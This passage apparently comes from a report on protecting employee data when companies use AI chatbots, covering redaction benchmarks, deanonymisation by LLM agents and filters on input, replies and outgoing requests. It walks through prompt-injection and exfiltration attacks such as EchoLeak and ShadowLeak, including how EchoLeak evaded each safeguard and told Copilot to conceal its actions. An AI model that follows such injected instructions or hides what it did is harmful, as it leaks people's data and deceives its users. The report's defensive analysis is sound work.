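| GLiNER | Trained detector | 0.32 | 42% |
| Privacy Filter | Trained detector | 0.51 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | General language model | 0.60 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 0.64 | 77% |

The two language models, which only had to find the data and not rewrite anything, did best in every language. They were also much better at finding partial details, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. Claude found 84 per cent of these and Presidio 2 per cent. However, artificial records may state someone's religion or illness more plainly than real messages do, which would make the most sensitive data easier to find.

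Pattern rules do best on data with a fixed format, but even this depends on the test. *PIIBench* (2026) requires a detector to get both the exact boundaries and the type of each piece of personal data right. Presidio had the highest F1 of the ready-made systems, at only 0.14. Piiranha, which was trained on a single personal-data dataset, scored 0.05.

Trained detectors rely heavily on nearby words. De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on short English examples that named the type of data before the data itself ("my home number is"), after it or not at all.

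| Type of data | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Account number | 100% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

*Recall of Privacy Filter.*

This could cause trouble with HR spreadsheets, where the words "home phone" may appear only once, at the top of a column of 500 numbers. Unusual formats also reduce recall, to 67 per cent when people write digits as words and to 63 per cent when they put odd spaces inside a name or number.

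An independent test by Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found bigger problems with names. Averaged over several collections of text, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.78 for email addresses, 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for names. On artificial medical consultations, its overall F1 was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for Presidio and 0.70 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model. Privacy Filter found 82 per cent of the personal data in the consultations, but only 32 per cent of what it flagged counted as correct. The second figure is misleadingly low because the benchmark counts only details about the writer as personal data, so flagging the name of a patient's sister counts as a mistake.

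A company can reduce such mismatches by fine-tuning the detector on its own documents and definitions. De Bourcy and colleagues fine-tuned Privacy Filter on a tenth of the training examples from the same benchmark, which also includes legal questions, and its F1 score rose from 0.55 to 0.96.

The accuracy of personal data detectors varies widely between languages. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared a small detector they built at Cisco, a network equipment company, with larger ones. They set every detector to wrongly flag at most 0.1 per cent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of data. At this setting, the Cisco detector found all the payment card, social security and tax numbers in an English test and 99 per cent in German, but only 65 per cent in Hindi and Telugu. A detector from NVIDIA found 66 per cent in English,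 41 per cent in Hindi and 51 per cent in Telugu.

OpenAI's own tests of Privacy Filter show smaller differences between languages, with recall of 93 per cent in Portuguese, 89 per cent in Hindi and 80 per cent in Hausa. Uppala found much larger differences for people's names in general texts, where F1 was 0.40 in English, 0.27 in Hindi, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Privacy Filter is designed not to remove the names of public figures, which probably lowers all four scores but is unlikely to explain why the score is so much lower in Ukrainian than in English.

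Published accuracy figures also depend on what the test's labellers counted as personal data. One benchmark labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing else in the sentence suggests a passport. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the benchmark under stricter rules about context. Their Cisco detector's recall for social security numbers was 92 per cent with the new labels and 24 per cent with the old ones, although its output was identical. The new labels suit the detector because it was trained on labels of the same kind. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed cases and chose the new labels about 70 per cent of the time.

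### The chance of removing every identifier

A recall of 95 per cent sounds high, but a message can contain many identifiers, and one may be enough to reveal who it is about. If a detector finds each identifier with probability *r*, and the misses are independent, the probability that it finds all *n* is *rⁿ*. For ten identifiers and a recall of 95 per cent:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

About 40 per cent of such messages would therefore still contain at least one identifier when they left the company. With 99 per cent recall, the figure would be about 10 per cent. To remove all ten identifiers from 95 per cent of messages, the detector would need about 99.5 per cent recall.

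In practice, misses tend to cluster. A detector that handles Hindi names badly might miss all ten in one message and none in the next. More than 60 per cent of messages could then come out clean, but those that didn't would expose more personal data. The harm also depends on what is missed. A leftover surname can identify someone even when everything else has been redacted, while a leftover order number may be harmless if the reader has no access to the order system. De Bourcy and colleagues advise keeping human review for sensitive work, including HR, and say that Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymity.

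An occasional miss can matter less in training data than in text sent to a provider, which has a phone number once it receives a single copy. Noor and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model is much less likely to reveal a value that occurs once in its training data than one that occurs ten times. A detector that removes nine of the ten copies of a phone number could therefore prevent most of the leakage.

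### What RedacBench found about usefulness

Removing more personal data from a text usually removes more of its other information too. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, March 2026) measured both effects on 514 real texts, mostly emails from Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. The researchers broke the texts down into 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from them. For instance, if someone writes about attending an internal meeting at a company, a reader can infer that they work there. The researchers also wrote 187 confidentiality policies, which determined whether each statement was sensitive.

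A model then redacted each text according to a policy, and another model judged which statements a reader could still infer. The security score is the percentage of sensitive statements that the redaction removed, and the usefulness score is the percentage of other statements that it kept.

| Model | Security: masking | Security: one rewrite | Security: two rewrites | Usefulness: masking | Usefulness: one rewrite | Usefulness: two rewrites |
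|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 | 63.4 | 80.9 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 78.3 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 51.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 59.1 | 44.4 |

*All scores are percentages.*

Masking left about half or more of the sensitive statements in place, whichever model did it. Rewriting removed more, but the rewriting that scored highest for security, at 80.9 per cent, also removed over 60 per cent of the harmless information. Qwen3-4B-2507 performed about as well as much larger models. It is small enough to run in-house, so an employer could rewrite HR messages without first sending them to a provider.

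Rewriting can also introduce errors. In the texts GPT-4.1 rewrote, 3.4 per cent of statements had no basis in the original. Some of these changes were deliberate, such as replacing a real name with a false one, but an accidental change to an employee's circumstances could end up in a letter or a personnel file.

These scores measure the removal of more than personal data, because many of the policies protect business plans or diplomatic matters. The judging model may also have been trained on the Enron and Clinton emails, so it could appear to infer a fact that it already knew and that the redaction had removed. The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may strike a better balance.

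### What remains after names are removed

Some details identify a person only to someone who already knows a little about them. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker with such knowledge could learn from redacted records. The attacker knows three facts about a person, worded differently from the record, and a search program finds the redacted record that best matches those facts. A language model then compares this record with the person's original record and scores how much of the original information it still contains.

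The researchers applied Microsoft's commercial redaction tool, Azure AI, to patient descriptions from American medical exam questions. The attacker could still get 74 per cent of the information, compared with 85 per cent without redaction, a reduction of 11 percentage points. Even without redaction the attacker could not get everything, partly because the search sometimes found the wrong record. The three known facts were enough to infer about 20 per cent of the information, so most of the leak came from the redacted records.

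Exam questions rarely name the patient, so the tool had little to remove. But the result was the same with real ChatGPT conversations, at 85 per cent before redaction and 74 per cent after. Azure AI looks for names, addresses and similar identifiers, and it left medical histories and social circumstances largely intact. In the HR message, it might remove Joan's name and phone number but leave her treatment, job and depot. A colleague who knows that the depot has only one forklift trainer would then learn that Joan has cancer.

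The 74 per cent refers to information, including harmless facts, not to the share of patients an attacker could name. The attacker in this test also starts with a particular person in mind. Identifying the author of an anonymous text is harder because the attacker does not know where to look.

### Identifying the people behind redacted profiles

In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that an AI agent can often identify people from anonymised text by searching the web. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who each person was. A language model summarised what each person had written and removed direct identifiers such as names, account handles and personal websites, but kept details such as employers, universities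 and interests.

From these summaries, the agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator could take hours to do the same work.

The sample makes the attack look more successful than it would usually be. People who link their account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to stay anonymous, and they probably reveal more in their posts than people who are. Lermen and colleagues say their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They expect the rate of wrong answers to be similar for other people, but precision could still fall. If the agent had made the same 25 mistakes but identified only half as many people correctly, 82 per cent of its answers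 would have been right.

A smaller test involved people who had not linked their accounts. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 33 interviews in which the scientists discussed their past research. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They had no list of the scientists' real identities, so the exact number is uncertain. Scientists may also be unusually easy to identify, because they publish papers about the work they describe.

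In a larger experiment, the researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News users for the accounts that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. When set so that 99 per cent of its answers were correct, the system found 45 per cent of the matches. An older statistical method found 0.1 per cent.

AI providers could try to detect such searches or train their models to refuse them. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because an attacker can divide the job into summarising text, searching and ranking candidates, all of which have many innocent uses. In the interview test, the agent refused or gave no answer in 22 of the 33 cases, but the researchers count these two outcomes together, so it is unclear how many attempts the safeguards stopped. They also suggest that websites limit automated collection and bulk downloads of users' posts, which would make large-scale attacks harder.

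### Why redaction helps less with aggregation

Redaction suits text that is being shared because the sender knows who will receive it and what they need it for. An AI provider does not need an employee's phone number to draft a letter about sick pay, and if the company removes the number before sending the message, the number cannot leak from the provider's copy.

With aggregation, the risk depends on what other information someone can combine with the text, and the redaction program usually has no access to that information. Lermen and colleagues showed this with Reddit users who discussed films in several of the site's communities. They tried to match each person's comments in one community with the same person's comments in the others, using only the films mentioned and the person's opinions of them. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3 per cent of people who had mentioned one film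 in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned at least ten. Redaction programs would not normally remove opinions about films.

Labels that replace names can still help someone build a profile. If [PERSON_1] means Joan in every message for a year, the provider can gather her absences, duties and complaints under that label and may eventually work out who she is. Using new labels for each conversation makes this harder, but the chatbot can no longer follow her case from one conversation to the next.

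Redacting text piece by piece causes a related problem, because a later sentence can make an earlier, harmless one revealing. When Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite texts in sections as they arrived, its security score fell from 64.1 to 55.2 per cent. Detectors can also miss personal data when the information needed to recognise it appeared much earlier. In one test of Privacy Filter, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. The detector recognised the number less often as the gap grew.

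*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no specification could cover all the private information in ordinary writing, because the same words can be private in one context and harmless in another. It concludes that redaction may reduce the risk by some unknown amount but cannot guarantee privacy. The later experiments support this, but they also show that the reduction can be measured for a particular attacker and set of texts.

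### Rewriting text until a model cannot guess

Defenders of redaction can reply that it was mostly weak versions that failed in these experiments. Removing names is not enough, because language models are good at inferring personal attributes from the rest of the text. Lermen and colleagues cite a system of four cooperating agents that did this from pseudonymous posts with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy. A stronger defence uses models' ability to infer attributes to protect the writer.

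In a method developed by Staab and colleagues, a language model guesses facts about the person from the text, rewrites the text to remove whatever supported the guesses, and then repeats both steps. From the HR message, the model might guess that Joan lives near Hull and works in a warehouse, and change the second sentence to "She trains colleagues at one of our sites."

Xin and colleagues tested three rounds of this method on the medical records, using GPT-4o for both tasks. They measured usefulness by how often another model could answer the exam question from the rewritten record.

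| Treatment of the records | Attacker finds the right record | Information still available | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Azure AI | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Rewriting against guesses | 54% | 47% | 62% |
| Artificial records with differential privacy (ε = 3) | Not applicable | 8% | 41% |
| Record removed completely | Not applicable | Not applicable | 44% |

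Rewriting against guesses protected people better than Azure AI. It worked less well on the ChatGPT conversations, where the attacker still found the right record 65 per cent of the time and could get 54 per cent of the information. Rewriting also made the medical records less useful. Having the original record raised the share of correct answers from 44 to 69 per cent, and rewriting lost more than a quarter of that improvement.

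The method mainly protects the facts that it is set up to guess. Staab and colleagues' version covers eight: age, sex, education, income, occupation, location, place of birth and relationship status. The search found the right medical record 39 per cent of the time when the attacker knew facts from the start of the record, where age and sex usually appear, and 64 per cent of the time when the attacker knew facts from the end, such as laboratory results. With this list, the rewritten HR message could hide Joan's workplace and still mention her chemotherapy. A company could add health to the list, but it would also have to anticipate every other kind of clue.

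The protection also depends on how well the defender's model guesses. An attacker may have a better model, or may have information about Joan that the defender's model lacks. When better models appear, the company cannot rewrite text it has already shared.

Differential privacy does not require anyone to anticipate clues. In Xin and colleagues' test, a model trained with it wrote artificial patient records to replace the real ones, and only 8 per cent of the original information remained available. But another model answered fewer exam questions correctly with these records than with no record. The researchers generated the records with GPT-2, so a newer model might produce more useful ones. Artificial records would not help the HR officer, because a letter about Joan's sick pay must be based on her real absence.

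## Filtering incoming content, replies and outgoing requests

Redaction protects a message before the company sends it to a chatbot. But the chatbot also reads emails from strangers, writes replies and calls tools, and personal data can leak at each of these steps. Filters check this traffic as it passes. Some are trained models that estimate how dangerous a text is, and others are fixed rules, such as a ban on loading images from unknown websites.

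Microsoft (2025) calls the trained models probabilistic defences, because they make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. It calls the fixed rules deterministic, because a good rule can guarantee that one particular attack fails. Microsoft prefers rules where possible, but nobody has yet found one that reliably detects hidden instructions.

### One request and three checkpoints

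The HR officer in the earlier example again asks a chatbot to summarise the day's job applications. This time, the hidden instruction in one applicant's email is to look up employees' home addresses and send them to an outside website.

A detector examines the email before the application adds it to the prompt. If the detector flags the email, the application can leave it out and tell the officer. Otherwise the model receives the instruction and may follow it.

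A second filter checks the reply before the officer receives it. It could mask home addresses, which don't belong in a summary of applications. But if the chatbot has already sent the addresses through a tool and then written a normal summary, the reply contains no evidence of the theft.

The last checkpoint controls the links, messages and tool calls that could carry data out. It can stop the request to the outside website even if the detector missed the email.

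| Checkpoint | What it examines | What can get past it | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | Emails, documents, web pages and tool results | Instructions that read like ordinary business; false information that contains no instructions | Leave the passage out, or warn the user |
| Reply | Text, links and images on their way to the user | Data in a disguised form; data that has already left through a tool | Mask the data, or remove the link |
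| Outgoing requests | The destination and contents of links, messages and tool calls | Data sent through an approved destination; information that the mere timing or choice of a request gives away | Block the request, or ask the user |

### How a detector recognises hidden instructions

A typical detector is a small model trained on examples of attacks and of harmless text. It gives each passage a score, and the application raises an alarm if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Microsoft trained its detector, Prompt Shields, on known attack techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. Its alarms can also go to the customer's security team, which can compare them with other suspicious events.

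A detector's training examples largely determine what it recognises. Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attack Atlas* that many attacks in one collection start with almost the same phrase, so a model may learn little beyond that phrase. Such a detector would miss a politely worded attack but might flag the CV of a security specialist who quotes the phrase. They also note that an input filter has to block every attempt, including those the chatbot would have ignored, so it is more restrictive than a filter that looks for successful attacks.

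Some attacks contain nothing that looks suspicious out of context. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It posed as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring and asked for an employee's name and address to be sent to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests. Recognising it would require knowing that the meeting never took place and that the company has no such system. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and says that detectors do not usually catch such fully developed attacks. Similarly, adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against four detectors in 71 to 94 per cent of cases.

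Another approach is to check the model's internal calculations, instead of the text, for signs of an injected instruction. TaskTracker, a research method from Microsoft, does this as the model processes the text. An employer that rents its model through an online interface cannot access those calculations, so only the provider could use this method.

### Why most alarms can be false

Hostile documents are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's chatbot reads a million documents, of which 100 are hostile. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the hostile documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones would flag 90 hostile documents and 9,999 harmless ones.

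- It flags 90 of the 100 hostile documents and misses ten.
- It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless documents, or 9,999.

Of the 10,089 alarms, only 90 are real, which is a precision of 0.9 per cent. If someone spent a minute on each alarm, the checks would take 168 hours. In general, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *h* of hostile documents:

precision = *rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

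Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The table shows how this might look for the same million documents.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 2 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| As above | 90% | 1% | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 30 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
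| Very high | 40% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 29% |

*Invented rates, apart from the arithmetic.*

Switching from the 1 per cent setting to the low threshold would catch eight more attacks and cause about 40,000 more alarms, or 5,000 for each extra attack. For half of the alarms to be real at 90 per cent recall, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 11,000. To demonstrate this rate with 95 per cent confidence, a supplier would have to test about 33,000 harmless documents without a false alarm.

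Checking fewer documents can help more than changing the threshold. If all 100 hostile documents are among 50,000 emails from outside the company, a detector that scans only those emails still catches 90 of them but raises just 499 false alarms, so about 15 per cent of its alarms are real. However, it would not check an attack sent from a colleague's hacked account.

False alarms also accumulate within a single request. If the chatbot retrieves 20 harmless passages and the detector has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. If every alarm stopped the chatbot, nearly one in five ordinary questions would fail. Omitting the flagged passage is less disruptive, but the officer might receive a summary with an applicant missing. PIGuard, the detector that stopped the most attacks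 in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

A detector with low precision can still be worth using. If each check costs £1, the company in the example pays about £112 for every hostile document it catches. Even if the model would have resisted 95 per cent of those attacks on its own, the company pays about £2,240 per prevented theft, which could be a good price for keeping a salary file private. If attackers reword their emails until recall falls, each prevented theft costs more, because the detector catches fewer attacks while harmless documents still cause false alarms.

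Detectors also take time and computing power. Rawat and colleagues say that a model with about 100 million weights may be enough to detect some attacks, but that others require a larger one. The chatbot cannot safely read a passage until the check finishes, so a slow detector delays every request. An application builder could scan each email when it arrives, but would then need to scan old emails again whenever the detector improved.

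Microsoft's description of Prompt Shields gives no recall, false-alarm rate or delay, so an employer would have to measure them. To measure recall, it could start with the more than 370,000 attack prompts that Microsoft released from LLMail-Inject, a public contest with over 800 participants. Because these prompts are now fixed, the measured recall would probably be too high. To measure the false-alarm rate, the employer would have to test Prompt Shields on its own harmless documents.

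### ChatGPT's blocked names

Filters on replies can use the same detectors as redaction to find personal data, but they also have to check who is asking and what that person is allowed to see. They can miss data that the model has translated, abbreviated or encoded.

A list of forbidden words avoids most of these judgements, but it can be crude. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. Willison (2024) lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, had complained that ChatGPT made false and damaging claims about him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have his data deleted. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that OpenAI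 responded to the request by blocking his name.

According to an article in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake. OpenAI removed that block but did not explain the tool further. Techdirt reports that Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had not asked for a block and did not know why he was on the list.

Such a filter is useful to someone in Hood's position because there is no database entry to correct, and blocking his name at least prevents ChatGPT from repeating the claim with his name attached. But the filter covered only the consumer apps. OpenAI's interface for software developers still produced all six names, so other products built on the same models could repeat the claims.

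The block also stopped the many other people called David Mayer from using ChatGPT for a letter that included their own name. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* describes how Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, hid the name in faint text in an image and made ChatGPT stop when it read the image. A malicious applicant could use the same weakness to stop an HR chatbot from processing an application. Because the error was so conspicuous, users could find out who was on the list by trying names, although a privacy filter is meant to draw less attention to a person.

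### Filters that block memorised text

Some reply filters compare the model's output with its training data and block matches. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) presents one that prevents exact copying beyond a set length. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a ten-token sequence found in the training data. If so, the model must choose a different one.

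Searching hundreds of gigabytes for every token would take far too long, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact record of which runs of tokens occur in the data. Every run stored in the filter will match, but there are occasional false matches. For the 800-gigabyte Pile, a Bloom filter with every ten-token run took up 40.5 gigabytes. Leaving out runs that occur only once reduced it to 1.6 gigabytes.

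Both shortcuts can let personal data through. A filter that leaves out rare runs cannot block an employee's phone number that occurs only once, although a model is also less likely to memorise such a number. Many phone numbers are shorter than ten tokens, so the model could still write one if the surrounding words differed from the original.

The filter reduced copying at every model size tested, but models often produced near-copies instead. When the filter blocked a token, the models used a synonym, changed the punctuation or made a spelling mistake, and then continued with the memorised text. In 0.16 per cent of cases, the output was noticeably more similar to the original with the filter than without it.

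GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, had the same weakness. It offered a filter that blocked suggestions sharing about 150 characters with its training code. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from a video game, but Copilot wrote the whole function when the variable names were in French. Sometimes its output passed the filter without such prompting, for example because the capital letters were changed.

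Counting near-copies as well as exact ones raised the measured rate of memorisation by up to a factor of two. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their measure of similarity can miss some near-copies and wrongly count other text as copied. The more recent test by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found a difference of about a factor of four.

A memorised-text filter can also reveal what it is supposed to protect. If it blocks all training text, any sufficiently long passage the chatbot writes cannot have been in the training data. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, used this to test whether a given passage was in the training data. They made the passage so predictable that the model would normally repeat it. If the model did not repeat it, the filter had probably blocked it because it was in the training data.

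They used a version of this test on GitHub Copilot with code that programmers had added to a public project over several years. All the code written after October 2021 got through the filter, so GitHub probably last collected training data around then.

In a second experiment, the researchers put 1,000 private keys, which are long secret codes used to log in to computers, into a filter around GPT-Neo. They had not trained the model on the keys, so it could not have memorised them. They still recovered about 90 per cent of the keys by testing possible continuations one token at a time. Each key took about 340,000 queries on average, and the attack relied on knowing the standard text at the start of a key.

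An employer would notice if an employee sent 340,000 queries to its HR chatbot. But a shorter secret would probably take far fewer queries, and personnel files often start with standard wording. Training the model with differential privacy would not prevent the leak, because the filter uses the original records directly. A safer rule would block every private phone number, whether or not it was in the training data. This would not reveal which numbers were in the data, but it would also block numbers the user has a right to see.

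Filters that remember users' queries carry a similar risk. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a published defence for image classifiers that rejects any picture resembling an earlier submission. They sent it 2,000 pictures, half of which other users had supposedly submitted, and correctly identified every one of those from the rejections. If a detector that pools suspicious documents from many companies worked this way, one customer could find out what another had received.

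### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email. They called the attack EchoLeak. Like the later ReLeak attacks, it did not require the recipient to click anything. It began when the recipient asked Copilot a work question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past one safeguard after another:

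- **Detector of hidden instructions.** The email read like a normal request to its human recipient, so the detector did not flag it.
- **Filter on replies.** Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter recognised only one of the ways to write them.
- **List of approved websites.** The user's browser refused to load images from unknown sites. However, the list of approved sites included a Microsoft service that would fetch an address elsewhere on the browser's behalf.

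The stolen data was part of the address of an image, and the browser requested the image automatically when it displayed Copilot's answer. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says the attack could reach anything in Copilot's context at the time, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched, which for an HR officer might include a disciplinary file.

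EchoLeak was demonstrated, but no one is known to have used it to steal data. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft said it had fixed the problem before any customer was affected. Aim Security accepts this but says that most customers had very likely been at risk under Copilot's default settings. The company sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in making the danger widely known. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These ratings reflect how much harm an attack could do and how easy it would be, so they are not evidence that anyone carried one out.

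Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. It tried a first fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and completed the repair later that month. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that this was unusually long, partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about a new type of flaw.

Microsoft had already fixed a related weakness in July 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the attack, dating from that February, which made Copilot collect data from a user's inbox and hide it in a link that the user then had to click. Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, had a similar weakness, and Amazon responded by stopping it from displaying clickable links. Microsoft says it deals with the whole class of flaws whenever someone reports one, but the ReLeak attacks of 2026 showed three more ways to get data out of Copilot.

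Customers can also set Copilot to ignore emails from outside the company. That would have prevented EchoLeak, but it won't work for an HR department that wants Copilot's help with job applications.

### Controls on links, messages and tool calls

A web address can contain data, and whoever runs the website can read that data in the server's records. An agent can therefore give away an employee's home address by opening a link that contains it, without writing it in any message. A list of trusted websites offers only partial protection, because many reputable sites forward visitors to other sites, much like the Microsoft service in EchoLeak.

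OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter check. OpenAI runs a program that explores the public web without access to anyone's conversations and records the exact addresses it finds. ChatGPT may open these addresses automatically, since an address that was already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If an address is not on record, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. An address that an attacker had just built from an employee's data would fail the check, even on a trusted website.

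OpenAI combines this with a mechanism called Safe Url, which checks whether a request to a third party contains information from the conversation. If it does, ChatGPT either blocks the request or shows the user exactly what it would send. OpenAI says such cases are rare because its models usually refuse to follow the attacker's instructions, but it gives no figures for how many leaks the mechanism stops or how often it interrupts harmless requests. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an independent assessment, concludes that the controls have made attacks more complex without solving the problem.

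Other developers' controls have had gaps too. Willison had praised the way Claude's web-fetching tool avoids this kind of leak, but in 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul found a hole in its design. Even a perfect check on addresses would leave what Microsoft calls covert channels, in which an attacker learns something from whether the agent calls a tool at all. This conveys only one yes-or-no answer at a time, but that is enough to reveal whether an employee is on sick leave.

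The control also has to cover the system that sends the request. In ShadowLeak, another attack demonstrated in 2025, a malicious email made ChatGPT's deep research agent collect data from a connected Gmail account and send it to the attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on a company's own computers and browsers could have missed it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests.

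Messaging apps can leak data after a reply has left the AI provider. Apps such as Slack and Telegram can load a preview of any link in a message. The security company PromptArmor warns that loading a preview sends the same request as clicking the link, so an agent that replies through one of these apps can leak data as soon as its message arrives.

The most restrictive option is to cut most outside connections. OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026 and began to offer it on personal accounts in June (Willison, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting disables live web browsing, images from the web, deep research, agent mode and file downloads by ChatGPT. ChatGPT can still browse stored copies of pages.

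Lockdown Mode does not stop the model from reading hidden instructions. Instructions in an applicant's email could no longer make the chatbot send the salary file to a website, but they might still make it rank that applicant first. Data could also leave through connected apps, which the mode does not automatically switch off in company-managed workspaces. Administrators have to choose which apps to allow. OpenAI advises against any action that writes data where an attacker might see it, even in a trusted app. Actions that only read data are less likely to leak it, but they can supply the data that an attacker wants to steal.

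Companies can apply similar limits to messages and other tool calls. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds in the payment system because some callers will inevitably deceive the worker. Similarly, an ordinary program could let an HR chatbot email only addresses inside the company and open only one personnel file per request. The model could not override these limits, even if an email it read persuaded it to try.

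### When to block, mask or ask

Blocking is best when an action is rarely legitimate and could do serious harm. An HR chatbot doesn't need to load images from unknown websites to summarise applications, so blocking those requests would disrupt almost no legitimate work. Blocking works poorly when a detector raises many false alarms, unless users can easily get the missing document another way.

Masking is better when most of the text is harmless. If a reply about the company's sick-pay rules contains a colleague's phone number, the filter can remove the number and deliver the rest. The user can also see from the gap that something is missing. Masking doesn't help if the agent has already sent the data elsewhere, or if the remaining details still identify the person.

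When a decision depends on what the user intends, the application has to ask. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft relies on such consent where it cannot sufficiently detect or prevent the harm in other ways. The application has to give the user enough information to decide. A user cannot judge "Open this link?" but would probably stop at "Send 214 home addresses to a website outside the company?"

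Questions also become less useful if they come too often. OpenAI argues against short lists of trusted websites partly because frequent warnings about harmless links can teach people to click through without thinking. If only one in 112 of a detector's alarms is correct, an officer who approved everything it flagged would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, but would let through every attack it had caught.

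## Training staff and users

Filters can only check traffic that passes through them. If an employee photographs a payslip with a personal phone and asks a chatbot to explain the deductions, the request bypasses the company's software, and only the employee can prevent the disclosure.

Security training for AI aims to stop people from giving personal data to AI tools that should not have it. It also aims to help them recognise deception made with AI, such as a fluent email asking for payroll records or an imitation of a manager's voice, and to teach the people who build and administer AI systems to configure them safely. Success with one of these aims is little evidence of success with the others. For example, an HR officer who spots every fraudulent email may still paste a sickness record into an unapproved chatbot to save time.

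### Courses, warnings and exercises

Courses explain the rules in advance, often once a year. Warnings appear just as someone is about to do something risky. Exercises let people practise on invented cases and see what they got wrong.

| Aim | Course | Warning | Practice exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give less personal data to AI tools | Which tools the company has approved, and what data each may receive | "This text contains 12 home addresses. Remove them or use the approved tool." | Rewrite an invented sick-pay case so that a chatbot can help without knowing who it concerns |
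| Recognise AI-made deception | How attackers imitate colleagues, and how to check a request by calling a known number | A label on outside emails that ask for staff records | A simulated email, with feedback for anyone who falls for it |
| Configure systems safely | File permissions, connected apps and how long to keep logs | An alert that a new folder is open to the whole company | Find planted mistakes in a test copy of the HR chatbot |

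*Examples of what each format could contain.*

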